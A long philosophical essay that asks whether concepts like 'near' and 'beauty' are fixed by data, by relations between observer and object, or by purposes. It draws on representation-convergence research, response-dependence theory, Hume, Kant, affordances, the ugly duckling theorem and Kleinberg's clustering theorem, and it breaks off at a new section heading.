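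One way to compare two networks is to check whether they place the same items close together. A researcher takes, for example, 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researcher finds the ten other pictures with the most similar representations in a vision network, and then the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language network. The score for a picture is the share of the ten that match, and the overall score is the average:

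(1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

*n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of neighbours, and Nₓ(i) and Nᵧ(i) are the neighbours of item *i* in the two networks. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 1 per cent here.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the reported convergence came from how it was measured. Some measures give networks with longer lists of numbers higher scores, even if the lists are random. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recorded the best score each time, and counted only agreement above what shuffling usually produced.

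Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. On a standard measure of the items' overall arrangement, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The better models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart they were. The same pattern appeared when language models were compared with sufficiently large video networks. Gröger and colleagues named the weaker claim, that networks converge only on which items are neighbours, after Aristotle.

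The weaker claim may be too weak. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the local and global measures in the earlier comparison differed in more than scale, since the local measure used only the identity of neighbours and the global ones used distances. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each network, then counts how many links the two networks share. Agreement on this measure also survived the correction and generally rose with ability.

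Agreement fell when You and colleagues also required the common links to have matching lengths. After putting the distances on a common scale, they multiplied the credit for each link by exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the link keeps about 91 per cent of its credit when τ is 1, and less than a hundredth of 1 per cent when τ is 0.01. The strictest versions of the test therefore show that the distances in the two networks aren't nearly identical, but they could still be roughly similar.

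There is some reason to expect such differences. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which studies which learning conditions make each kind of agreement reliable across separate training runs, cites an earlier result about networks that make predictions through a simple final layer. The representations in these networks are fixed only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one direction more than another, so two networks could contain the same information but differ in the distances between items.

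### What the networks have in common

Shuffling the captions rules out chance, but the networks could still agree because their data has a common source. People took the photographs and wrote the text. Their cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and their pictures mostly show things on a human scale, such as dogs and chairs. The networks also share some inductive biases, including a tendency towards simple solutions. A network that learned only from simulations of quantum systems or folding proteins might group things by quantities that have no everyday name. So agreement among today's networks may reflect what people notice as well as how the world is organised.

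A defender of convergence can answer that this only shows the data are too narrow, and that a network also trained on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would come closer to a single model of reality. But people also designed the instruments that produce these data, and pointed them at what interested them. Physics gives some further reason to doubt that one model would result. Treating light as rays works well for most of what a lens does, but it fails at the bright edges where rays bunch together, and there physicists have to treat light as waves. A network that learned from everything might similarly end up with several descriptions, each suited to a different scale.

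The common source explains less than it might seem to. Photographers choose a tiger's pose and tend to centre the animal in the frame, but they don't choose its stripes. A language network can associate tigers with stripes because people wrote about stripes they had seen. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the view that networks track some structure in the world as it appears to humans, but it does not show that any learner would find the same structure. Testing that would require networks trained on data that depend much less on human choices.

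### What the view concedes about evaluative words

Davis himself argues that people can build a shared map of living things on the facts of evolutionary history, because good science would eventually bring them to agree about that history. He treats this as different in kind from his own opinions about what tastes good on pizza. "Good on pizza" is a *value-laden* category, meaning that nobody can apply it reliably without information about what people want or care about. Pineapple contains sugar no matter who is eating it, but that doesn't make it a good topping for someone who hates sweet pizza.

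The view can still explain a good deal about such words, because people's tastes are part of the world and have a structure of their own. Someone who knows a friend's taste well can predict which paintings the friend will find beautiful. But the view gives no reason to adopt one person's taste over another's. The logarithmic rule penalises someone who was sure that a friend would love a painting and was wrong, but it doesn't penalise the friend for not loving it.

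## The view that they are relations between observer and object

On a third view, beauty and nearness are real, but they are relations between an observer and an object. Whether a friend will love a painting, for example, depends on both the friend and the painting. A property such as velocity can be relative to an observer without being made up by the observer, though critics often equate the two.

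### Relative without being subjective

Suppose a passenger walks at 5 km/h towards the front of a train that is travelling at 100 km/h. Her velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train, 105 relative to the ground, and 205 relative to a train coming the other way at 100. Her speed can only be stated relative to a frame of reference, meaning whatever counts as standing still. Once the frame is chosen, her velocity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A radar gun on the platform would read 105 whatever its user believed, and if she walked into the door at the end of the carriage, the force of the impact would depend on her speed relative to the train.

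A claim is *relative* if it is true or false only once another term is specified. It is *subjective* if its truth depends on what somebody feels or thinks. Velocity is relative without being subjective. The claim that Ann had a headache on Tuesday is subjective, but it is true or false without adding "relative to" anything. The argument that beauty is unreal because it depends on who is looking therefore needs a further premise, since the same reasoning would make velocity unreal.

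The comparison with velocity fits nearness better than beauty. Even a suitcase on a luggage rack can serve as a frame of reference, but a picture can be beautiful to Ann only if she is capable of pleasure. Beauty may therefore be subjective as well as relative, although it would still be a fact that this picture pleases Ann. Simple arithmetic also converts velocities between frames, but nobody has an equation that converts Ann's verdict into Ben's. Finally, all steadily moving frames are equally good in physics, while most people who argue about films think that some judges are better than others.

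### A formula, with colour as the model

Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, credits the philosopher Mark Johnston with introducing the term "response-dependent" in 1989. With small variations, philosophers who use it have in mind a formula like this:

*x* is C if and only if observers S would respond to *x* with R in conditions K.

For the concept *red*, the response R is that the thing looks red, the subjects S are people with normal colour vision, and the conditions K include good light. Because the formula uses the word "would", a tomato in a dark cupboard still counts as red. Defenders also hold that the formula is true *a priori*, meaning that anyone who understands the word "red" can work it out without experiments.

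Under the formula, someone can still be wrong about whether a thing is red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives the examples of a colour-blind person and someone in poor light. The philosopher Crispin Wright spelled out the conditions, which require an attentive observer with normal eyesight and light like that outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. He couldn't define them as "whatever conditions lead people to the right answer", because under those conditions people would judge everything correctly, including shapes, and the formula would no longer identify anything special about colour.

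Wright's main concern is which side of the formula explains the other. He takes the question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the acts pious, and Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are already pious. Wright sides with Euthyphro about colour and with Socrates about shape. If a tile looks square but its sides turn out to be unequal, it isn't square, and we know only from experience that the way shapes look usually matches their measurements. Instruments don't have the same authority over colour. A spectrometer measures the light that a tomato reflects, but somebody first had to look at coloured things to establish which readings to call red.

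A red chameleon sitting in the dark on a green carpet is an awkward case, because it turns green when someone switches on the light to judge its colour. The formula implies that the chameleon was already green in the dark, because it would have looked green in good light. *The chameleon's revenge* (2011) notes that such counterexamples can arise whenever bringing about the conditions might change the object. Wright's solution was to put the conditions first: *if* K holds, then *x* is C if and only if S judge that it is. This removes the false answer, but the new formula does not determine the colour of a chameleon in the dark.

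### Filling in the formula

Suppose a shop is 700 metres from a house, and "near" means reachable in ten minutes. The shop is near for a person who walks at 5 km/h, who covers about 830 metres in that time, and for a cyclist at 15 km/h, who covers 2.5 kilometres. It is not near for someone who walks at 3 km/h and covers 500 metres. If a flooded underpass adds a detour of 300 metres, the first walker needs twelve minutes, so the shop is no longer near for her. The shop is in the same place in every case, and only S and K change.

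If the response R were *judging* that the shop is near, a walker with a poor sense of distance could make the shop near just by believing that it is. R is better defined as *arriving* within ten minutes, which can be checked with a clock. But then nearness is not response-dependent in the strict sense, because Pettit requires the response to involve an impression of how the thing looks or seems. Nearness is relative to a traveller, much as velocity is relative to a frame of reference.

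For beauty, R is presumably some kind of pleasure in looking or listening. If S is Ann alone, the formula describes what Ann likes. If S is everyone who walks past, it describes popularity, and if S is people who have studied pictures for years, it comes closer to what critics mean by beauty. The conditions also matter, because a glance and a month's acquaintance can produce different verdicts. Hume observed that a florid kind of beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. The formula therefore leaves most of the argument about beauty unsettled, because people can still disagree about who belongs in S.

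### Hume's judges

Hume denied that beauty is in objects, but he held that the joint verdict of good critics is the standard of beauty. He compared this to colour. People call the colour a thing shows to a healthy eye in daylight its true colour, and they don't rely on what a man with jaundice sees. Good critics have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised on many works and compared them, and have cleared their minds of prejudice. They need practice because a first impression is usually confused, and comparison because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire them.

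Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key shows that the two men noticed something the others had missed. It does not show that leather makes wine worse, since a third man might have noticed the leather and enjoyed it. So the story supports a way of choosing the judges, but the verdict still depends on what they like.

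Hume thinks it is a question of fact whether someone is a good judge, even if people argue about it. He expects good judges to agree in the long run, and points out that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because schools taught Homer to the people who became critics. Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. So even if S includes only excellent judges, the formula will sometimes give several answers.

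### Kant's demand

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, agrees that a judgment of beauty rests on a feeling of pleasure. But he noticed that people talk about beauty and wine differently. A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant won't mind being corrected to "pleasant to me". Kant thinks it would be laughable to defend a poem as "beautiful for me". Someone who calls it beautiful demands that other people agree, whether or not he has found that they usually do. If this is right, no opinion poll could establish that a poem is beautiful.

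The demand needs some justification if it rests only on a feeling. Kant first argues that pleasure in beauty is *disinterested*, meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the thing to exist. If someone is asked whether a palace is beautiful and replies that its owner wasted the people's labor on it, they have answered a different question. Kant infers that a pleasure that doesn't depend on private wants must come from something everyone shares. This inference looks weak, because a person's pleasure in a certain kind of music might have nothing to do with wanting anything and still come from a childhood that few others had.

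The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* sets out Kant's fuller explanation, which relies on two mental abilities, imagination and understanding. They normally work together to recognise a thing as, say, green or square. When someone perceives something beautiful, the two abilities do the same kind of work without settling on any concept, and this "free play" is pleasant. Everyone needs both abilities to recognise anything at all, so Kant thinks that everyone can be expected to share the pleasure. Critics object that if free play occurs in all perception, everything should seem beautiful. If it requires something extra, then everyone's ability to recognise a green square doesn't show that everyone can feel it.

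The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) finds this explanation implausible but thinks Kant described the problem correctly. Most people believe their taste has improved since they were young, which implies that some of their earlier judgments were mistakes. Some experimental philosophers have used questionnaires to challenge the idea that people think of judgments of taste as correct or incorrect. The encyclopedia replies that people often misdescribe their own practice, and that those who say all taste is relative still argue about music. That is a fair point about questionnaires, although arguing about music may only show that people like others to share their tastes. Philosophers also disagree about what Kant meant. *Universality without Normativity* argues that his "demand" is part of his account of how it feels to make such judgments and how people talk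 about them, rather than a claim about how others ought to judge.

Kant's point about disinterest also bears on the view that beauty lies in the observer's motives. If he is right, beauty can be a relation between an object and an observer's capacity for pleasure without depending on what the observer wants. Nietzsche thought it unrealistic to separate beauty from people's passions in this way, and Kant's example of the palace doesn't rule out that Nietzsche was right about other cases.

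### Seats, stairs and water in the refrigerator

The relation can depend on the observer's body instead of the observer's tastes. In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal. A surface that is level, flat, rigid and large enough will support a person, and if it is also knee-high, the person can sit on it. A child's knees are lower than an adult's, so a bench may be a seat for the adult but an obstacle for the child. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube, because the hand can't span it.

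Gibson describes affordances as in a sense "objective, real, and physical", but adds that they are neither objective nor subjective, or perhaps both. The addition seems unnecessary, because the ratio of a bench's height to a leg's length is as objective as either measurement. People are also good at judging such ratios. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that in 1984 the psychologist William Warren asked people which stairs of different heights they could climb. They judged correctly, and their answers varied with the length of their legs.

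An affordance doesn't change with what the animal wants. An apple is still edible for someone who isn't hungry. Nearness is only partly an affordance. If a person can walk to the shop in ten minutes, that is an affordance, and it stays the same when she has no errand there. But whether ten minutes is short enough to count as near depends on the errand.

In *Clouds and eggplants*, on the website Meaningness, the writer David Chapman argues that what counts as water depends on what a person wants it for. In his example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. A friend says yes, then explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant. This answer is useless to someone who is thirsty. Elsewhere on Meaningness, Chapman imagines the same answer in a biochemistry laboratory, where it is a helpful warning because a trace of moisture would ruin a chemical. He also imagines two people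 lost in the desert who find an eggplant growing in an abandoned refrigerator, and for them the answer might be lifesaving.

Chapman treats categories as tools for getting things done, but he doesn't think every use of them is acceptable. On Meaningness, he calls them *interactive*, because people treat something as an eggplant in the course of shopping or cooking, and *accountable*, because someone who treats a doubtful object as an eggplant may have to explain why. In an ordinary kitchen, nearly everyone would take the question to be about water to drink and find the friend's answer annoying.

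He also says that a list of meanings, such as "drinking water" and "chemical water", would not solve the problem. The thirsty person might accept weak lemonade, and no list could cover every such possibility. If so, nobody can write out S and K completely. For many purposes this matters little, since a walking speed and a time limit settle most questions about nearby shops. The purpose also determines whether the moisture in the eggplant is a good answer to the question, but not whether the moisture is there.

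### Choosing the observers

An obvious objection to the relational view is that the choice of S looks arbitrary, since anything could be beautiful given suitable observers. The objection has little force for nearness, because a person who asks whether a shop is near already has a walking speed and a reason for going. Pettit gives a more general answer for colour. People who use the word "red" want to talk about the same feature of things, so they learn to ignore misleading appearances, such as how a shirt looks under a green lamp. The favourable conditions are those that best help speakers agree on a common feature, so the practice of using the word determines which conditions those are.

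This answer depends on observers converging, which Pettit and his colleague Frank Jackson admitted might not happen. Applied to beauty, it also risks circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Wright encountered this problem in morals. Only a morally suitable person can judge whether a remark was culpably insensitive, but deciding who is suitable already requires moral judgment. "People with good taste" would fail as a definition of S for the same reason. Hume's tests mostly avoid the problem, because someone could check whether a critic has practised, or holds a grudge against the painter, without knowing which paintings are beautiful.

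A related worry is that tomatoes would stop being red if everyone became colour-blind. Wright replies that S refers to people as they actually are, so the tomatoes would stay red even if nobody could see that they were. The same reply would keep a painting beautiful after a change in fashion. But people living after the change could also take S to refer to themselves, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either generation. Practice and prejudice are relevant to choosing the observers for beauty, so the choice is not arbitrary, but two groups of experienced and fair-minded critics could still disagree permanently.

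### Whether things please because they are beautiful

Johnston himself raised a harder problem, the *missing explanation* argument. People say that a tomato looks red *because* it is red. But if being red is just being such as to look red, this means only that the tomato looks red because it is such as to look red, which seems to explain nothing. Likewise, if a painting pleases people because it is beautiful, then its beauty can't consist in its pleasing them. *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) lists several theories the argument threatens, including Euthyphro's account of piety and John McDowell's comparison of values with things people perceive.

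Pettit replies that "red" can name an ordinary physical property, such as a pattern in the light that a surface reflects, and that this property causes the tomato to look red. Human responses explain only why "red" came to name that property. *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence* similarly claims that people's responses help to settle what counts as "yellow" but don't make things yellow. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepts that Johnston's argument defeats the usual formula and recommends a change like the move from behaviourism to functionalism. Roughly, behaviourists identified pain with a tendency to wince, while functionalists identify it with whatever state causes the wince, so that pain can explain wincing.

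These replies work well for colour but less well for beauty. A sonnet, a mountain and a face share no obvious physical property that could cause the pleasure they give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers of art accept that a thing's beauty depends on its other features but deny that any interesting laws lead from those features to beauty. There may therefore be no single property that "beautiful" names.

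A defender of the relational view can still answer Johnston, because explanations of this kind are not always empty. "The glass broke because it was fragile" implies that an ordinary knock was enough to break it. "Ann liked the painting because it is beautiful" can work in the same way. If S is a large group of practised judges, the sentence implies that Ann's pleasure was not a quirk, and that she didn't like the painting merely because her daughter made it. The painting's colours and proportions then supply the details of the explanation. The reply fails only if S is Ann herself, because the sentence then means that she liked the painting because it is the sort of painting she likes.

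### Whether the view is one of its rivals in disguise

People who think beauty lies in the observer can cite the formula as support because it defines beauty by a feeling, but so can people who think beauty is in the world, because a tendency to please is a feature of the painting. Psychologists have similarly disputed whether affordances are features of objects or relations between objects and animals.

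The relational view differs from the claim that beauty is only a projection. The abstract of *Response-Dependence* describes the position that colours and values are "not in the world at all" as extreme. On the relational view, a canyon that nobody has seen can be beautiful, because it would please people who saw it. The view also differs from the claim that good concepts are those on which all learners would converge. An adult can sit on a rock that a toddler has to climb, so the two can classify it differently without either being wrong.

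The more modest versions of the rival views are compatible. Someone could accept that only purposes make one cut-off for "near" better than another, that people's tastes are part of the world's structure, and that beauty is a relation. The views conflict over the stronger claim that no dataset contains these concepts, since a table with columns for the traveller and the errand could be enough to determine which shops are near.

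## Whether data alone fix what is near to what

A table with columns for the traveller and the errand can determine which shops are near only if somebody has also decided how to measure distance. Engineers must make the same decision when they write programs to compare songs or photographs. These programs treat each item as a point whose coordinates are its recorded features, and count two items as similar if their points are close together. Whether "near" means closeness between places or similarity between data points, which items count as near can change while the items stay the same.

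By Pythagoras's theorem, the point Q = (1, 2) is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 from (0, 0) and the point P = (3, 1) is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 away, so Q is nearer. Converting the second coordinate from yards to feet multiplies it by three. Q becomes (1, 6), which is 6.08 away, and P becomes (3, 3), which is 4.24 away, so P is now nearer. The order reverses when the multiplier passes about 1.63, and the coordinates alone don't determine whether the multiplier should be above or below that figure.

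This is not much of a problem for places on flat ground. Anyone who measured east in yards and north in feet would be mistaken, because a stick keeps its length when it turns from east to north. Stretching one axis can still make sense for measuring travel time. On a street grid where each block east takes a minute and each block north takes three because it is uphill, P is six minutes away and Q is seven.

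A song's tempo and loudness have no common unit, so nobody can say in general how many beats per minute equal a decibel.

Statisticians often deal with this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the items vary on that feature. The data then seem to determine the scale, since the result is the same in feet as in yards, but the result also depends on which other items are in the collection. If both coordinates vary equally, Q stays nearer. If someone adds items that make the first coordinate vary three times as much as the second, dividing by the standard deviations has the same effect as multiplying the second coordinate by three, and P becomes nearer, although neither P nor Q has moved. The method also gives every feature equal weight, even a useless one such as the last digit of a song's catalogue number.

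### Counting shared features

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that counting the features two things have in common doesn't help with the problem of scale. He named the result the theorem of the *ugly duckling*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) gives a careful version of the proof, which is short when there are only two features.

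Suppose that every bird on a pond is either yellow or grey, and is on either the left or the right side. That makes four kinds of bird. A *predicate* is anything that is true or false of each kind, such as "yellow" or "grey or on the left", and two predicates count as one if they are true of the same kinds. Each of the four kinds can satisfy a predicate or fail to, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. Now pick any two different kinds. A predicate that is true of both can still be true or false of each of the other two kinds, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. Every pair therefore shares exactly four predicates:

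| Shared by yellow-left and yellow-right | Shared by yellow-left and grey-right |
|---|---|
| yellow | yellow if on the left, grey if on the right |
| yellow or on the left | grey or on the left |
| yellow or on the right | yellow or on the right |
| yellow or grey | yellow or grey |

The birds in the left-hand column have the same colour, and those in the right-hand column differ in both colour and position, but the number of shared predicates is the same. With *n* kinds there are 2ⁿ predicates, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If resemblance is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the two, it is always one third, so a cygnet would resemble a duckling as much as two different ducklings resemble each other.

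Most people would reply that "yellow if on the left, grey if on the right" isn't a real feature, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes it without excluding too much. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and", provided that something has them, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson, following an earlier critic, shows that this rule leaves each thing with only one property. If "round" and "red" are both properties of a ball, then "round and red" is a property too. But "round" is true of exactly the same things as "round, or both round and red", which contains an "or". Armstrong's rule allows this only if "round" and "round and red" are the same property. By the same reasoning, "red" and "round and red" must be the same property. Two different things would then have no properties in common.

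Blumson's solution is to keep all the predicates but give some more weight than others. Philosophers disagree about what the weights represent. Nelson Goodman thought they reflected what is important to people, and David Lewis thought they reflected how natural a property is, regardless of what anyone cares about. Blumson works out some logical rules for the weights that both sides could accept. For example, "red" must have at least as much weight as "red or green". These rules don't determine whether "yellow" should have more weight than "yellow if on the left, grey if on the right", because neither predicate implies the other.

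People don't experience all things as equally similar, and Harnad (2003), in *Cognition is categorization*, attributes this to their senses. Human vision gives more weight to colour and shape than to position or the number of feathers, and people don't detect most of the features that a logician could list. According to Harnad, evolution set some of these weights, because ancestors who could quickly tell colours apart left more offspring. The weights therefore depend on human bodies and their history, and an animal that navigates by sonar presumably has different ones.

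### More concepts than examples can choose between

Examples alone can't supply the missing weights, because there are too many ways to generalise from them. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky borrows a textbook exercise about learning which days are good for tennis. The sky has three possible values, and temperature, humidity and wind have two each, which makes 24 kinds of day. If any set of these kinds counts as a concept, there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible concepts.

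A simpler learner might consider only rules that fix some features and ignore the rest, such as "warm and humid". There are 109 of these, including the rule that no day is good. If each example eliminates about half the remaining rules, seven examples are enough to find the right one. But this learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because that rule is not one of the 109.

Forty yes/no features allow 2⁴⁰ kinds of object, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) concepts, a number with roughly 331 billion digits. The simpler learner would still need only about 64 examples, but a learner open to every concept would need to see every kind of object. Suppose it has seen all but one. For every concept that fits the examples and includes the last kind, there is another that fits equally well and differs only in excluding it. A learner that treats all concepts alike therefore has no reason to guess either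 way about any kind of object it hasn't seen.

Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", meaning that a learner rules out far more concepts in advance than the evidence does. This is a strong argument against the idea that data alone can determine what a learner concludes. But the bias need not come from what somebody wants, since a preference for short rules would also rule out concepts in advance.

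### Kleinberg's theorem

Even if everyone agrees on the distances between points, it may still be unclear which points belong together. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that receive only the distances and divide the points into groups. He proposed three properties that a good method might be expected to have:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the groups, so miles and kilometres give the same result.
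- *Richness*: every possible division of the points is the right answer for some set of distances. In the words of *Why I Don't Buy Clustering Axioms* (2009), there "isn't any bias" that prevents a particular division.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together, and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay as they are.

No method can have all three properties. If one did, then by richness it would keep three towns separate at some distances, say 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, and put them all in one group at others, say 2 kilometres between each pair. Dividing the first set of distances by ten gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 kilometres, and by scale invariance the towns are still separate. But moving the towns in the second set closer together can produce the same distances, and by consistency those towns are still in one group. The method would have to both separate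 the towns and group them, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other starting distances, because dividing the first set by a large enough number makes every distance in it smaller than its counterpart in the second.

Kleinberg also showed that methods can have any two of the properties. One common procedure starts with every point alone and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, so it needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it loses richness. If it stops when the remaining gaps are all longer than 300 metres, it loses scale invariance. If it stops when they are all longer than a tenth of the greatest distance between any two points, it loses consistency. A person who wants to park once and walk between shops has a good reason to choose the 300-metre rule, because how far they can walk doesn't depend on how large an area the map covers. An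 astronomer grouping stars might have no reason to prefer any particular length.

Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman replied in 2008 that the contradiction comes from requiring a method to return a single answer. They considered measures that score the quality of every possible division. Consistency then requires only that a division's score doesn't fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. When the three towns move closer together, the score for a single group can't fall, but the score for three separate towns may rise by more and overtake it. They showed that some measures satisfy versions of all three requirements. This removes the contradiction, so Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that the idea of a good clustering is incoherent. But several measures meet the requirements, and they can rank the same divisions differently.

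Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon argued in 2012 that people shouldn't expect to choose between clusterings without knowing what they are for. Harnad gives the example of newborn chicks, which people may want to sort by sex or by species. Both ways of sorting are correct, so a program that only looks for similar chicks can't tell which one the farmer needs. Experts say that learning to sort chicks by sex takes years of practice under a teacher who corrects mistakes, and most trainees never reach the highest level.

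However, a farmer's needs determine only which way of sorting chicks is useful, not which chicks are male. Two researchers computed which visible features distinguish the sexes and taught these features to novices, who soon sorted chicks at a level that normally takes months of training.

### How people use "near"

People find it hard to say exactly at what distance something stops being "near". *Acquiring Approximate Spatial Representations of Spatial Relations* describes a 1980s program, the Spatial Relations Acquisition Station, that worked this out by asking them questions. It produced a *compatibility function*, which gives each distance a number for how well "near" describes it. The number can fall gradually as distance increases, so "near" doesn't need a fixed limit.

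Later experiments used pictures and maps. In a study reported in 1996, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler showed people an O at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 positions. People rated how well "The X is near to the O" described each picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). The geographer Mark Gahegan asked 50 people with some experience of mapping software to rate how close objects on a map were to a given object. In both experiments people could see the whole layout at once, without having to travel through it.

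Worboys (2001), in *Nearness relations in environmental space*, instead asked people about places on a university campus, which they had to know from moving around it. Duckham and Worboys analysed data of this kind using three values, so a pair of places could be near, not near or somewhere in between. They also looked for sets of landmarks from which they could partly infer whether other places were near each other. Geometry gives some reason to expect this to work. Two buildings within 100 metres of the library can't be more than 200 metres apart, so their nearness to the library is a clue to whether they are near each other. Landmarks would not help if judgments of nearness depended only on each person's mood.

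"Near" is also often asymmetric, unlike distance. The distance between a kiosk and a cathedral is the same in both directions, but it sounds more natural to say that the kiosk is near the cathedral than that the cathedral is near the kiosk. One way to model this is to let the limit depend on the second object. If "near the cathedral" means within 300 metres and "near the kiosk" means within 50, then at a distance of 200 metres the kiosk is near the cathedral, but the cathedral is not near the kiosk. The asymmetry therefore rules out a single cut-off for all pairs, but a table of each building's size or importance might be enough to predict it.

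Burigo and Coventry, in *Context Affects Scale Selection for Proximity Terms*, tested whether objects that a sentence doesn't mention can also affect how people judge nearness. In three experiments, people rated how well "near" and "far" described scenes that contained a third object. This object was always as far from the reference object as the one people were judging, but its position varied. They report that context affected the scale people used. A formula that contained only the distance between the two named objects would miss this effect.

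Only some of these effects are evidence that nearness depends on motives. A third object is part of the scene, and a camera could record it. The number of hospitals in a district is on the map, and may explain why people would call a hospital nearby at a distance that seems too far for a café. The scene doesn't fix how long someone has for lunch, because two people standing at the same spot could have different amounts of time. The experiments with pictures mostly show that "near" depends on other features of the scene as well as on one distance.

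These findings also apply to language models, which learn "near" largely from written text. Travellers were writing about the Lake District in the sixteenth century, long before trains or cars, and they used the same word that a driver might use in a hotel review today. No single distance fits all these uses, but a model trained on them may still learn how the word varies with the way people travel, if the texts contain enough clues. A question such as "Is there a bakery near the station?" doesn't indicate how the person is travelling, so the model has to prompt the user for this or assume a typical traveller.

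### Weights from simplicity and prediction

The strongest reply to Watanabe and Kleinberg is that a learner could choose its weights without sharing any human purpose. Yudkowsky proposes drawing simple boundaries around the regions where things are unusually crowded. "Yellow" is then a better concept than "yellow if on the left, grey if on the right", because it is shorter to describe.

Which definitions are short depends on the language. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the ugly duckling theorem and Goodman's puzzle about emeralds as cases of the same relativity. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. "Grue" needs a long definition in English, but in a language that had "grue" and its opposite "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need one.

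The same thing can happen on the pond. Suppose a bird is "matched" if it is yellow and on the left or grey and on the right. In a language whose basic words are "yellow" and "matched", a bird's position takes longer to describe, because "on the left" becomes "yellow and matched or grey and unmatched". Similarity also changes. In English, a yellow bird on the left differs from a grey one on the left in one feature and from a grey one on the right in two. In the other language, these numbers are reversed.

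Mathematicians have a partial answer. A translator of fixed length can convert any program from one general-purpose computer language to another, so the shortest descriptions of a thing in the two languages can differ in length by no more than the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters for descriptions millions of characters long, but the translator may be much longer than the descriptions of "yellow" and "matched", so the limit guarantees almost nothing for them.

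Crowding has a similar problem, as Yudkowsky admits when he calls his own proposal "a bit chicken-and-eggish". A learner can't tell where things are crowded until it has divided up the world to some extent. Suppose five shops are 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 metres from a house. The first three are crowded together on an ordinary ruler, but all five are evenly spaced on a scale where each step doubles the distance.

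Prediction does better, because the world can show that a weighting is bad. A yellow duckling that swims across the pond stays yellow but may stop being matched. A year later the yellow birds are ducks and the grey one is a swan, as their colour, but not their position, predicted. A learner that started with "matched" as a basic word would have to keep revising its description of each bird, and would do better with "yellow". It could discover this without having any goal that involved ducks. If all possible patterns were equally likely, no weighting would predict better than guessing, but the world evidently has more order than that.

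The success of a weighting still depends on what else is around. In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, Harnad worries about eating mushrooms picked by Soviet immigrants in America. The features that reliably separated edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in Soviet Georgia might fail in the American state of Georgia, where different species grow. He also imagines a machine that sorts pictures of trees and animals by drawing a line across part of each picture and counting the separate legs or trunks it crosses. If there are two or more, the machine classifies the picture as an animal. This method fails for a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. These examples show that a single weighting may not be best everywhere. But because which mushrooms grow in a place is a fact and not a purpose, they don't support the view that concepts lie only in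 motives.

A learner also needs to know what to predict, as with the scoring rule for dolphins. Tempo is a good guide to whether people can dance to a song, but loudness is a better guide to whether the neighbours will complain. A learner asked to predict both would need to know how much each kind of mistake matters before it could settle on one measure of similarity. It could keep two measures instead, but then it would have no single answer to which songs are most alike.

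Prediction can settle more for places. A program with no purposes of its own could learn from enough records of journeys on the hilly grid that each block north takes a walker three times as long as a block east, and it would then rank P as nearer than Q. The ranking would reverse if the records came from a delivery drone that flies in straight lines at a steady speed. Neither set of records would show whether six minutes is a short enough walk for someone who has left a pan on the stove.

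## How much of a beauty judgment can be predicted from the object

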